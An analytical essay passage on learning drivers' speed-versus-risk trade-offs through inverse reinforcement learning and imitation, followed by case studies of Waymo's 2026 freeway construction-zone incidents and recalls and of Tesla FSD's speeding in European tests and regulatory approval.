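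Hong and colleagues also worked out a limit on *D* for people with false beliefs about the consequences of their actions. The limit grows in proportion to both the error in the believed probabilities and the size of the largest reward or penalty. If a driver misjudges a risk by only 1 in ten million, multiplying that error by a weight of 40 million minutes gives 4 minutes, which is the entire saving in the two-choice example.

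Their experiments were more encouraging. In simulated grids and a game called Lunar Lander, they gave artificial players mistaken beliefs or too little patience, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the bias. Ten people then played a version of Lunar Lander in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad whose position the observer must infer. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were skilled would probably place the pad too close to the middle. As the researchers adjusted their model of a skilled player to behave more like the real ones, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

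This is good evidence that small errors are often harmless, but the test was easy in two ways. The observer had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in a policy trained on the players' own games, so each step brought it closer to the real players. Someone modelling drivers has no comparable way to tell which changes are improvements.

When an observer tries to infer a person's values, assuming the wrong kind of error can do more harm than the person making many errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases in several environments, including one with a car. When the observer knew the bias, inference still worked fairly well, and some biases even made it easier. Wrongly assuming that the mistakes were random harmed inference far more than any difference between the biases did.

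In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away for him to notice. An observer concludes that the small reward must be almost as good as the large one. Similarly, a driver who races towards a red light may seem to value a few seconds highly, when he has only failed to look more than a hundred metres ahead.

### Choosing among the weights that still fit

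Even if the driver has no false beliefs, his two choices are consistent with any weight between 13 million and 40 million minutes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider how a machine should act somewhere new when many reward functions still fit the demonstrations. They sort existing methods into three groups. We can compare these on a new road that would save the driver 2.5 minutes but add a risk of 1 in ten million. Taking the road is right if his weight is below 25 million minutes.

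Some methods pick any reward function that fits the driver's behaviour, so the car might use a weight of 15 million and accept, or 35 million and refuse. Others guard against the worst case. Accepting could leave the driver up to 1.5 minutes worse off on balance, if his weight is 40 million, while refusing could leave him at most about 1.2 minutes worse off, so the car refuses. A third group averages over the possible weights. If all weights in the range are equally likely, their average is about 27 million and the car narrowly refuses.

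However, the average depends on what the observer treats as equally likely. The observer could instead treat all values of the risk that the driver would accept per minute saved, which is 1 divided by the weight, as equally likely. The average weight is then only 22 million, and the car accepts. Neither assumption is obviously more neutral.

Lazzati and Metelli found a similar bias in a popular method that treats all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Some policies are optimal for a larger share of these functions than others, so the method favours them before it has any demonstrations. They instead start by treating every policy as equally likely. They then calculate the average, or centroid, of a bounded set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and the machine plans with that. Because expected reward is a weighted sum, the plan that does best for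 the average reward function also does best on average across the set.

Treating all policies as equally likely at the start is a sensible default when the demonstrations are the only evidence. For driving, an engineer knows much more, including that almost nobody wants to crash, and has little reason to start by assuming that a policy of hitting walls is as likely as any other. The method also requires a known rule connecting the driver's reward function to his behaviour, so it would average over the wrong range if applied to the mistaken driver.

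### What other evidence can add

A machine can narrow the range of reward functions that fit a person's behaviour by asking what the person would do in other situations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes a program that samples many reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far and forms a best guess at the right policy. For each situation, it uses nearly the worst of the sampled cases to calculate how much worse that policy might be than the ideal one. It asks the person what to do where this possible loss is greatest, and stops once the loss is small everywhere.

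In simulated grids, this reduced losses faster than asking about random situations. Brown and colleagues also tried it on a simulated three-lane highway, where the questions concerned rarer situations as demonstrations accumulated. But the car always travelled at twice the speed of the others and could only change lanes, so the test did not involve trading speed against risk.

A good question for the driver in the two-choice example is whether he would accept a risk of 2 in ten million to save the same 4 minutes. If he says yes, his weight seems to be between 13 and 20 million, and if he says no, between 20 and 40 million. But if his weight is really 30 million and he mistakenly believes he saves 8 minutes, he will say yes, and the new range will exclude his true weight, which the old range of 13 to 40 million included. Brown and colleagues assume that people make random errors but not systematic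 ones, and good questions narrow the estimate without testing that assumption.

Questions can also target how a person judges uncertain events. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds on the model that Singh and colleagues used, in which a driver considers a range of probabilities and prepares for the worst of them. In an earlier driving game, the range inferred for one participant covered almost every possible probability, so the data had ruled out very little. Chen and colleagues let the machine choose what happens next so that the person's response is likely to rule out more, and the estimates settled faster in their experiments. But they assume that the machine already knows the person's cost function, which includes the weights an engineer would want to learn.

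Stated preferences could supply those weights. If a question gives the minutes and the risk in numbers, the driver doesn't have to estimate either. We still have to assume that he can make sense of a risk of 1 in 10 million and would answer as he would on reflection. This is doubtful, since Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. Asking about speeds instead of minutes would be worse, because the time-saving bias affects people's answers as well as their driving. Combining answers with behaviour does not remove an error that both contain. And if the two disagree, as they did for most people in Basu's study, someone still has to decide which to follow.

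Measuring beliefs separately is more promising for time. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate why with a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. Knowing what she believes about the cards would settle which explanation is right. It is easy to ask a driver what he believes about time. If he says before the trip that he will save 8 minutes and he actually saves 4, the observer can use the range of 27 to 80 million. This assumes that he acts on the belief he reports.

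There is some evidence that this helps. Hong and colleagues report that Reddy and colleagues (2018) inferred rewards more accurately by also learning people's mistaken beliefs about how the world would respond. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases more generally from demonstrations on similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

Beliefs about risk may be harder to use for inferring a driver's values. A driver who believes the added risk is zero will accept it however much weight he gives to risk, so we can't infer that weight from his choice. The people in Fuller's film experiment believed the added risk was close to zero at moderate speeds.

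Finally, a machine can keep a probability for each possible weight instead of settling on one. This helps only if the true explanation is among those it considers. In the earlier noisy-choice example, an observer who saw the same two choices five times became about 90% sure that the weight was 20 million. A driver with a weight of 40 million who believed he was saving 8 minutes would make both choices about 96% of the time. As the observer saw more of this driver's choices, it would soon become nearly certain of the wrong weight.

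If the observer also allows for the mistaken belief, the possible weights run from 13 million to 80 million, and observing more choices of this kind will not show which belief is right. A car designed to satisfy every weight in that range would take a risk of 1 in ten million only if it saved at least 8 minutes, although a driver at the bottom of the range would take it to save 1.3 minutes. Somebody has to decide whether that caution is worth the extra travel time.

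### When copying behaviour is enough

An engineer may reply that a car doesn't need to know what the driver values, since Abbeel and Ng's method can match an expert's performance without identifying those values. If the car meets the same traffic on the same motorway and matches the driver's average speeds and gaps, it will save as much time and take about as much risk as he did, whatever his reasons.

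A car that matches features of a driver's recorded behaviour is guaranteed to do about as well as he did only if the recordings cover the situations the car will meet and the features include everything he cares about. The car also needs similar abilities, since a machine with faster reactions takes less risk at the same gap. Finally, the result has to be acceptable even with the driver's mistakes. If he misjudged the time saved, the car will do about as well as he did, which is worse than he would have done if he had judged it correctly.

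Learning the weight a driver gives to a death seems most useful when the car has to drive somewhere other than where it learned, but the driver's mistakes may be different there. Suppose he overestimates the time saved by a factor of two on the motorway and, because the bias reverses at low speeds, underestimates it by half in town. If his true weight is 40 million, he drives as if it were 20 million on the motorway and 80 million in town. A car that copied him separately on each kind of road would reproduce both behaviours, but one that learned the weight on the motorway and used it in town would give a death a quarter of the weight he seems to give it there.

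Recordings of the same driver in town would reveal the discrepancy, but not whether he misjudges time or cares more about a crash where there are pedestrians.

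## Unusual road situations and Waymo's trouble on freeways

When a car that perfectly copies a driver's speeds and gaps meets a scene that nobody recorded, it will probably do whatever works in the ordinary scenes that look most similar. Occasionally that is the worst available choice. In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed lanes on freeways (American motorways), although the company reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

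### When the best habit is wrong

Suppose a car on a freeway detects traffic cones ahead. In 999 such scenes out of 1,000 the cones close the neighbouring lane, and in the remaining one they close the car's own. Braking hard in an open lane carries a penalty of 1 point, for the delay and the risk that someone hits the car from behind. Driving on into a closed lane carries a penalty of 200. The average penalty per scene is then 0.2 points for always driving on and about 1 for always braking. A car that can't tell the scenes apart should therefore drive on, even though in one scene out of 1,000 it will head at full speed towards people repairing the road.

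A car that can distinguish cones closing its own lane from cones that leave it open should brake whenever the chance that its lane is closed exceeds about one in 200. Flashing lights behind the cones might raise that chance to one in two, but only for software that has learned what the lights imply. So a car can weigh speed against risk correctly and still make the wrong decision because it misjudges which scene it is in.

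Recordings of human driving are a poor way to learn to handle unusual situations because they contain so few of them. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), the Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network on 30 million examples of expert driving, or about 60 days' worth, and found that it could not handle complex situations by copying alone. If those drivers averaged 40 km/h and crashed as often as Goodall's average American, the recordings had about a one in five chance of containing a crash. To supply the missing experience, the researchers altered recorded drives so that the car was off course and had to recover, and they penalised the network for simulated collisions.

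A learned policy's mistakes also lead it into unfamiliar situations. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the number of mistakes made by a program trained to copy an expert can grow with the square of the length of the task, so a drive twice as long may contain four times as many. The following year, they and Gordon proposed a remedy in which the program drives, an expert labels what it should have done in the positions it reached, and the program trains on those labels too. This stopped a kart from falling off the track in a racing game, where more recordings of good laps had not helped because they hardly ever showed a kart about to fall. A robotaxi between the cones of a closed lane faces a similar problem, since few recordings show drivers there.

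Copying can fail even in familiar scenes if the network relies on something that accompanies the real reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that can see a brake light on the dashboard. In the recordings, the light is on whenever the driver is braking, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian the driver is braking for. It scores well on the recordings, but on the road it never brakes, because it brakes only when the light is on and the light comes on only when it brakes. In the paper's experiments, giving a program its own previous action as an input made it copy more accurately but perform worse.

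The car's own motion can mislead a network in the same way. A car doing 100 km/h will nearly always be doing about 100 km/h a moment later, so a network can closely match most recorded driving by continuing as before. Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past movements in half of their training examples to prevent this.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation did well in easy scenes that the recordings covered, but adding reinforcement learning reduced failures in the hardest scenes by over 38%. In 2025 Waymo released 4,021 short recordings, about 12 hours in all, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. If that is a share of driving time, 12 hours of such scenes take at least 40,000 hours of driving to collect. Human raters scored several possible paths through each scene, because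 the recorded driver's path is not always the only sensible one.

### Waymo's first year on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov had called freeway driving very easy to learn but very hard to master, according to the French technology site Clubic.

Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that in Phoenix, one of its cars on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway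 construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride in May when he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up.

These 13 incidents happened on only three dates. Seven human drivers probably would not all have misread the lane closures that night, but cars running the same program can easily make the same mistake.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of which had new software by 29 June. The company told NHTSA that it had begun to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Holt (2026) reported the cars' return about a month later in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The 25 June date may refer to a limited restart.

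The new software did not solve the problem. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company made a change on 6 November meant to keep its cars away from such lanes, but three more entered lanes closed off by cones on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes a very similar event on 5 November, in which three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Either there were two groups of three cars or one of the dates is wrong.

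Also on 6 November, a Waymo came up behind police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared. It tried to get past, and officers had to block it with their patrol cars. Accounts of its driving differ. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes it edging towards an opening and hesitating, while Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

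On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the new incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes. As of 30 November it had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

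### Seeing, understanding and weighing

A car might drive into a closed lane because it doesn't see the closure signs, sees them but doesn't know what they mean, or understands them but gives something else priority. Waymo told NHTSA in June that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, and that those in the Bay Area wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. Waymo did not specify how often each happened.

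Even where the priorities were wrong, Waymo describes a car that drove into one danger to avoid another, not one that took a risk to save time. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its cars drive more aggressively, but the June filing does not connect that to the closed lanes.

Waymo's recall over school buses is a clearer example of an ordinary rule applied in the wrong situation. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Some Waymos stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that it had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses, which is considerate in almost any other situation. According to the longer passage quoted in *Waymo Driverless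 Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a waiting car could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations now under investigation happened after Waymo had reported the fault as fixed.

Two other recalls also involved cars that at first responded correctly. On faster roads, a Waymo that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The other recall, filed on the same day as the one over closed lanes, followed a collision at an intersection where a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. These cars had detected the unusual situations, so better sensors alone would not have been enough.

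The police on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one after moving to California. He slowed down anyway, because police swerving in front of him with their lights on clearly didn't want him to pass. He didn't know the convention but could work out its purpose. The Waymo evidently detected the patrol cars, because it tried to go around them, as it might properly do with a parked delivery van. That suggests it misinterpreted the scene, though Waymo's statement on the ban dealt only with the construction zones and gave no cause for this incident.

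Koopman blames Waymo's move to end-to-end learning from examples for its trouble with subtle details, such as a space between two cones, according to Clubic's summary of his remarks to The Verge. Such software can go wrong when something familiar turns up in an unusual context, which fits the research on misleading cues. In most driving recordings, a gap wide enough for a car leads somewhere a car may go, so a network could learn to treat any such gap as open to traffic.

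His diagnosis is plausible but unproven. Waymo does not say in its filings which part of the software failed, and hand-written rules also fail in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee. The rule about not obstructing buses may have been a hand-written rule that failed this way. Waymo also disputes that its system is purely end-to-end. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, it describes software that can be trained as a whole but keeps an explicit representation of objects and roads, with a separate layer that checks the planned path. If that layer was running on the freeway, it must also have accepted the paths into the closed lanes.

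The June remedy addressed both causes that Waymo had named. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and give them priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which is useful even when recognition fails. But the DMV's complaint and the November recall show that cars still entered construction zones in at least 11 cases after the update.

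### Less room for second thoughts

A car that misreads a scene at low speed can usually stop and reassess, but this is harder on a freeway because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 70 metres from 70 mph. Freeways do have no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) calls them the roads that were supposed to be easiest for automated cars.

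Suppose a car enters a closed lane with a works lorry stopped 60 metres ahead. At 25 mph, the car can carry on for four and a half seconds before it has to brake. At 70 mph, it would hit the lorry at about 26 mph even if it braked at once.

Waymo's cars can ask a remote employee for help when they are unsure, but this takes time. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), The Verge's transportation editor, Andrew Hawkins, points out that the delay becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. At that speed, a car waiting two seconds for an answer would travel 63 metres and would already have reached the lorry.

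Needless caution is also more dangerous at higher speeds, because a car that brakes hard for a harmless row of cones may be hit from behind. Slowing gently at the first sign of roadworks is a reasonable compromise. At 50 mph the braking distance is 36 metres, so the car in the example could stop with more than a second to spare. Driving at 50 instead of 70 mph over a kilometre of suspected roadworks adds about 13 seconds to the trip. A passenger might well find that annoying if most of the suspicions were false, but the people working behind the cones bear much of the risk of the faster speed and save no time from it.

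### How this fits with Waymo's crash record

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, but does not describe the method behind the figures. Waymo researchers described the company's method in an earlier peer-reviewed comparison (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

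Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rate per million miles, regardless of fault, with the rate of police-reported crashes among ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas. They adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and for injuries that people never report to the police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the difference is too large to dismiss as chance. Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, though outsiders can check much of the crash data because the company has to report it to NHTSA.

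That comparison covered only surface streets and used miles driven through January 2025, ten months before Waymo opened freeways to the public. It therefore provides almost no evidence about freeway driving, though it is good evidence about city driving.

Crash counts alone are also unfair to Waymo. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's own analysis found that its crash rate per million miles has been falling. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or an injury. The June filing does not include how often human drivers enter closed lanes per mile, so it cannot show whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at avoiding them.

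Counting deaths would be a very slow way to judge Waymo's safety on freeways. Waymo would need to drive about 1.5 billion kilometres on freeways without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the illustrative 2 per billion kilometres from the earlier motorway example. That is more than four times the 200 million miles it had driven on all roads by August, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Regulators therefore have to rely on warning signs such as cars among the cones, even when nobody is hurt. To get back onto California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which a low crash rate on city streets cannot establish.

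## Obeying the speed limit or matching traffic: the dispute over Tesla

Tesla deliberately gave its driver-assistance system ways to exceed the speed limit, whereas Waymo never meant its cars to enter closed lanes. The Tesla system, sold in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. In 2026 European governments had to decide whether to let it break the limit to keep up with traffic. Drivers face the same choice, usually without much thought, when everyone around them is doing 60 in a 50 km/h zone.

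### Is it dangerous to be the slow car?

The best-known evidence for keeping up with traffic comes from David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads. In 1964 he compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers who had crashed on main rural highways with speeds measured in ordinary traffic on the same roads. The crash rate followed a U-shaped curve, lowest for drivers close to the average speed or slightly above it, and far higher for those who were much slower or much faster.

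In 1971 the engineer Ezra Hauer offered an explanation. Overtaking creates a risk of collision, and a driver at the median speed takes part in the fewest overtakings. Suppose the neighbouring lanes hold five cars per kilometre, all doing 60 km/h. A car keeping to a 50 km/h limit is overtaken 50 times an hour, or once per kilometre. At 55 km/h it is overtaken 25 times an hour, and at 60 km/h not at all.

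This reasoning applies to a road with several lanes. On a narrow street nobody can overtake, so the cars behind have to slow down too. Their drivers may be annoyed and follow too closely, but anyone crossing the street is safer.

Solomon's curve probably exaggerates the danger of driving slowly. He had to rely on estimates of how fast the cars were going before they crashed, and errors in such estimates can produce a U-shaped curve even if speed has no effect on crashes. Suppose 98,000 of 100,000 cars drive at 60 mph, 1,000 at 50 and 1,000 at 70, and one car in 1,000 crashes whatever its speed. If the police misjudge the speed of a tenth of the crashed cars by 10 mph, half too high and half too low, about five cars that crashed at 60 will be recorded at 50 and another five at 70. The recorded crash rate at those two speeds will then be about six times the true rate.

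Many of Solomon's slow cars were also about to turn or had just joined the road. A later study in Indiana recorded speeds with sensors, and slow drivers' extra risk was much smaller once researchers left out the turning cars. The Australian studies that Elvik and colleagues reanalysed found no rise in risk among slow drivers like that in Solomon's curve.

The argument for strict limits is strongest where people walk. Suppose a car starts braking 0.7 seconds after a child steps out and slows at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, it stops in just under 11 metres. From 44 km/h, it would still be travelling at 39 km/h after the same distance.

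Cars that obey the limit can also make a road safer for everybody by lowering the average speed. If traffic in a 50 km/h zone averages 60 km/h and a fifth of the cars slow to 50, the average falls to 58, even if nobody behind them slows down. Under the power model with an exponent of 5.5, deaths would fall by about 17%. The model leaves out any harm from the wider spread of speeds, which worries supporters of matching traffic. A fleet that matches traffic keeps whatever average speed drivers have gradually adopted. If most cars eventually did this, the few people still driving themselves would determine the speed of all the cars.

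An automated car could also normally obey the limit and break it only for a good reason. Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, discuss speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. They would let a car break a rule to reduce the risk to people on the road, provided its behaviour is transparent enough for others to examine. They also want public bodies, with input from citizens, to define the software's goals, so that a company doesn't decide alone what counts as safer.

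Speeding up briefly to avoid a lorry drifting across the lane might meet these conditions, but speeding to save time doesn't. Doing 60 with everyone else in a 50 zone meets them only if keeping to the limit would be more dangerous, and later research gives less reason to think so than Solomon's curve did.

### From a number to Mad Max

Tesla drivers in North America used to set their own speed offset, the margin by which the car could exceed the limit. A driver comfortable at 10 km/h over the limit could set exactly that (Electrek, 2026). Version 14 of FSD, released in October 2025, replaced the offset with five profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth drives below the limit, and Mad Max exceeds it most aggressively. In *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, Magid reports trying every profile except Mad Max and worrying about danger or a speeding ticket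 in two of the four.

European drivers kept the speed offset when Americans lost it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Tesla doesn't offer the five profiles in Europe. Drivers there also have "contextual max speed", which adjusts the car's maximum speed to the flow of traffic and, like the offset, can take it over the limit.

The American control seems unlikely to return. Basenor's *Tesla FSD and Speed Limits*, a post on a vendor's blog, reports that Tesla's vice-president of AI confirmed this in August 2026 and that the company is working on "better learning users' implied preferences". If the car learned these preferences from how often a driver presses the accelerator, for example, it could not distinguish a driver who enjoys speed from one who overestimates the time it saves.

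A profile makes the trade-off harder to see than an offset does. Someone who sets an offset of 10 km/h knows roughly how fast the car will go, while someone who picks Hurry is choosing a driving style that Tesla has defined. But an offset doesn't specify how much risk to accept for the time saved, either. In Europe the offset is a percentage, and driving 10% over the limit saves about 11 seconds per kilometre where the limit is 30 km/h, but under 3 seconds where it is 120. The same setting therefore saves four times as much time per kilometre on a residential street as on a motorway, and on a residential street much of the added risk falls on people outside the car.

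### Two nights and a morning in Brussels

Johanna.be, a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested a Tesla Model 3 over about 400 km. According to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*, the tests ran from the afternoon of 20 July 2026 to the morning of 22 July. The group used the standard mode, set the offset to zero and switched off contextual max speed, so neither function should have taken the car over the limit.

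Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that a Tesla exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested in the Brussels region, averaging 44 km/h on those stretches. The car also displayed the wrong limit on most of the stretches tested. Citing the World Health Organization, the group says a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h.

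According to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026), the figure of 44 km/h is the average of the highest speeds that the car reached on each of 16 stretches, out of 29 tested. Its typical speed on those stretches must have been lower.

In residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, the car drove too fast in 5 of 12 cases. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids this, and the supervising driver had to stop several attempts. However, the group found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians, and it often gave way to them.

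Human drivers in Belgium break the same limits. In 2021 the road safety institute Vias found that 64% of drivers exceeded the limit in 30 km/h zones when traffic was flowing freely, and that the mean speed was 33 km/h. On a quick comparison, the Tesla appears to speed about as often as people do, but by a much larger margin.

But the two averages measure different things. Vias's 33 km/h includes the 36% of drivers who kept to the limit. If those drivers averaged 26 km/h, the rest averaged about 37 km/h. Johanna.be's 44 km/h leaves out every stretch where the car obeyed the limit and uses the car's top speed on each of the others. A roadside survey normally records a vehicle's speed at one point, which is seldom where it is fastest.

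The shares aren't comparable either, because a car has more chances to break the limit over a whole stretch than at a single point. The Tesla's share in free-flowing traffic was 59%, according to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*. With only 29 stretches in all, chance could move that figure by more than 15 percentage points in either direction. To find out whether the Tesla speeds more than Belgian drivers do, someone would have to record both on the same streets.

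### A wrong limit or a preference for speed

A driver who does 44 in a 30 zone may be in a hurry or may think the limit is 50. The Tesla's screen gives evidence of which limit its software was using. Autoblog.nl reports that the car often recognised the 30 sign and displayed it, then a few seconds later displayed 50 and adjusted its speed, without having passed another sign. A Citroën C3 with ordinary sign recognition displayed the correct limit on all the same stretches, so unclear signs are unlikely to explain the Tesla's errors.

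Most of the speeding in Brussels was therefore probably a mistake. Tesla's software uses maps as well as cameras, and it may have followed an outdated map instead of the sign. Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* explains that the general limit there is 30 km/h and that only certain major roads allow 50 or 70. Software that assumed a limit of 50 on ordinary city streets would be wrong almost everywhere in the region. Tesla has not confirmed either explanation.

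The wrong limit can't fully explain the car's speed. The car displayed a wrong limit on about 90% of the 29 stretches, or about 26 of them, but exceeded 30 km/h on only 16. So on at least about ten stretches, it kept to 30 although the screen showed a higher limit. Traffic may have held it back on some of them. The software may also treat the limit as a ceiling and choose a speed below it based on what it has learned about similar streets.

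Even handling a misread speed limit can involve a trade-off between speed and risk. When a sign and a map disagree, the software needs a rule for choosing between them. If it always chose the lower limit, the car would sometimes drive at 30 km/h where 50 is allowed, which adds 48 seconds per kilometre. Always choosing the higher limit would avoid that delay, but the car would drive too fast down some streets full of pedestrians.

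Speed limits that apply only at certain hours are another difficulty. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a 100-day road test in Australia in which FSD had trouble with school zones. A petition in the United States also concerns FSD's behaviour in school zones.

Tesla's own results look much better. *Article 39*, Tesla's collection of evidence for European regulators, reports that FSD passed 649 of 652 tests in school zones and 196 of 199 on "living streets", where pedestrians have priority. These tests took place in six cities between June and November 2025, so the roads and probably the software differed from those in Brussels. A test counted as failed only if the safety driver took over, so a car doing 26 km/h in a 20 km/h zone would have passed if the driver let it continue.

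### Tesla's comparison with surrounding traffic

Tesla claimed in a study released in early September 2026 that cars using FSD match the speed of surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively. The study is probably the analysis of maximum speed in Tesla's evidence for regulators, which uses 708 randomly selected moments from the company's European test fleet. In each, the traffic-following function had raised the car's maximum speed, the car was over the limit its software had detected, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction just ahead or behind.

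Tesla removed the moments when the car or the traffic was moving below 25 km/h, which left 680. In 668 of these, or 98%, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it was going slightly faster than the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

This is fair evidence that the function seldom makes the car drive faster than everyone else. But the sample includes only moments when the car was already speeding, so the study can't show how often the car speeds. The results also leave out empty roads, where nobody could defend speeding as keeping up with traffic.

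The choice of comparison also favours Tesla. If the only other vehicle nearby is following the Tesla at the same speed, that vehicle's speed is the median speed of traffic, so the Tesla counts as matching traffic even though it is setting the pace.

Tesla argues that following traffic corrects the error when the car detects too low a limit. This is sensible up to a point, because if every car on a wide road is doing 90 and the map has a limit of 50, the map is probably wrong. But traffic is a biased guide to the limit on streets where most drivers exceed it, as in the zones that Vias surveyed. In Brussels, the displayed limit was too high rather than too low, and following faster traffic would not have corrected that.

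The Belgian test and Tesla's study don't contradict each other, because Johanna.be had switched off the function that Tesla was studying. The Belgian test found that the car speeds because it gets the limit wrong, while Tesla's study found that the car rarely goes faster than the cars around it when Tesla's software lets it speed on purpose.

Tesla reports that cars using FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions on non-highway roads in North America than its cars under manual control with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. A supporter could argue that a car with fewer crashes may be worth having even if it speeds. But Tesla concedes that it did not adjust these figures for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and drivers may well switch the system on when driving is easy. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving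 safety claim in Dutch approval process* reports that outside researchers also dispute a safety claim the company made in the Netherlands. Even a real reduction in collisions wouldn't show that speeding contributed to it, since a car with the same software and a strict speed limit might have even fewer.

### How the permitted excess fell from 50% to 10%

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after about 18 months of testing. It used Article 39 of an EU regulation, which lets a country approve new technology that existing rules don't fully cover. The approval is valid in the Netherlands, and other countries may recognise it while the EU decides whether to extend it to all members.

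RDW says that FSD is driver assistance, that the driver must always stay in control, and that correct use contributes to road safety. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that it assessed data from cars driven in Europe and collected its own. In June the Dutch reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", a phrase quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. At the American average crash rate that Goodall gives, human drivers would have had about 93 crashes over that distance, so the significance of the Dutch report depends heavily on which incidents count as relevant. The distance is also far too short to support any conclusion about deaths.

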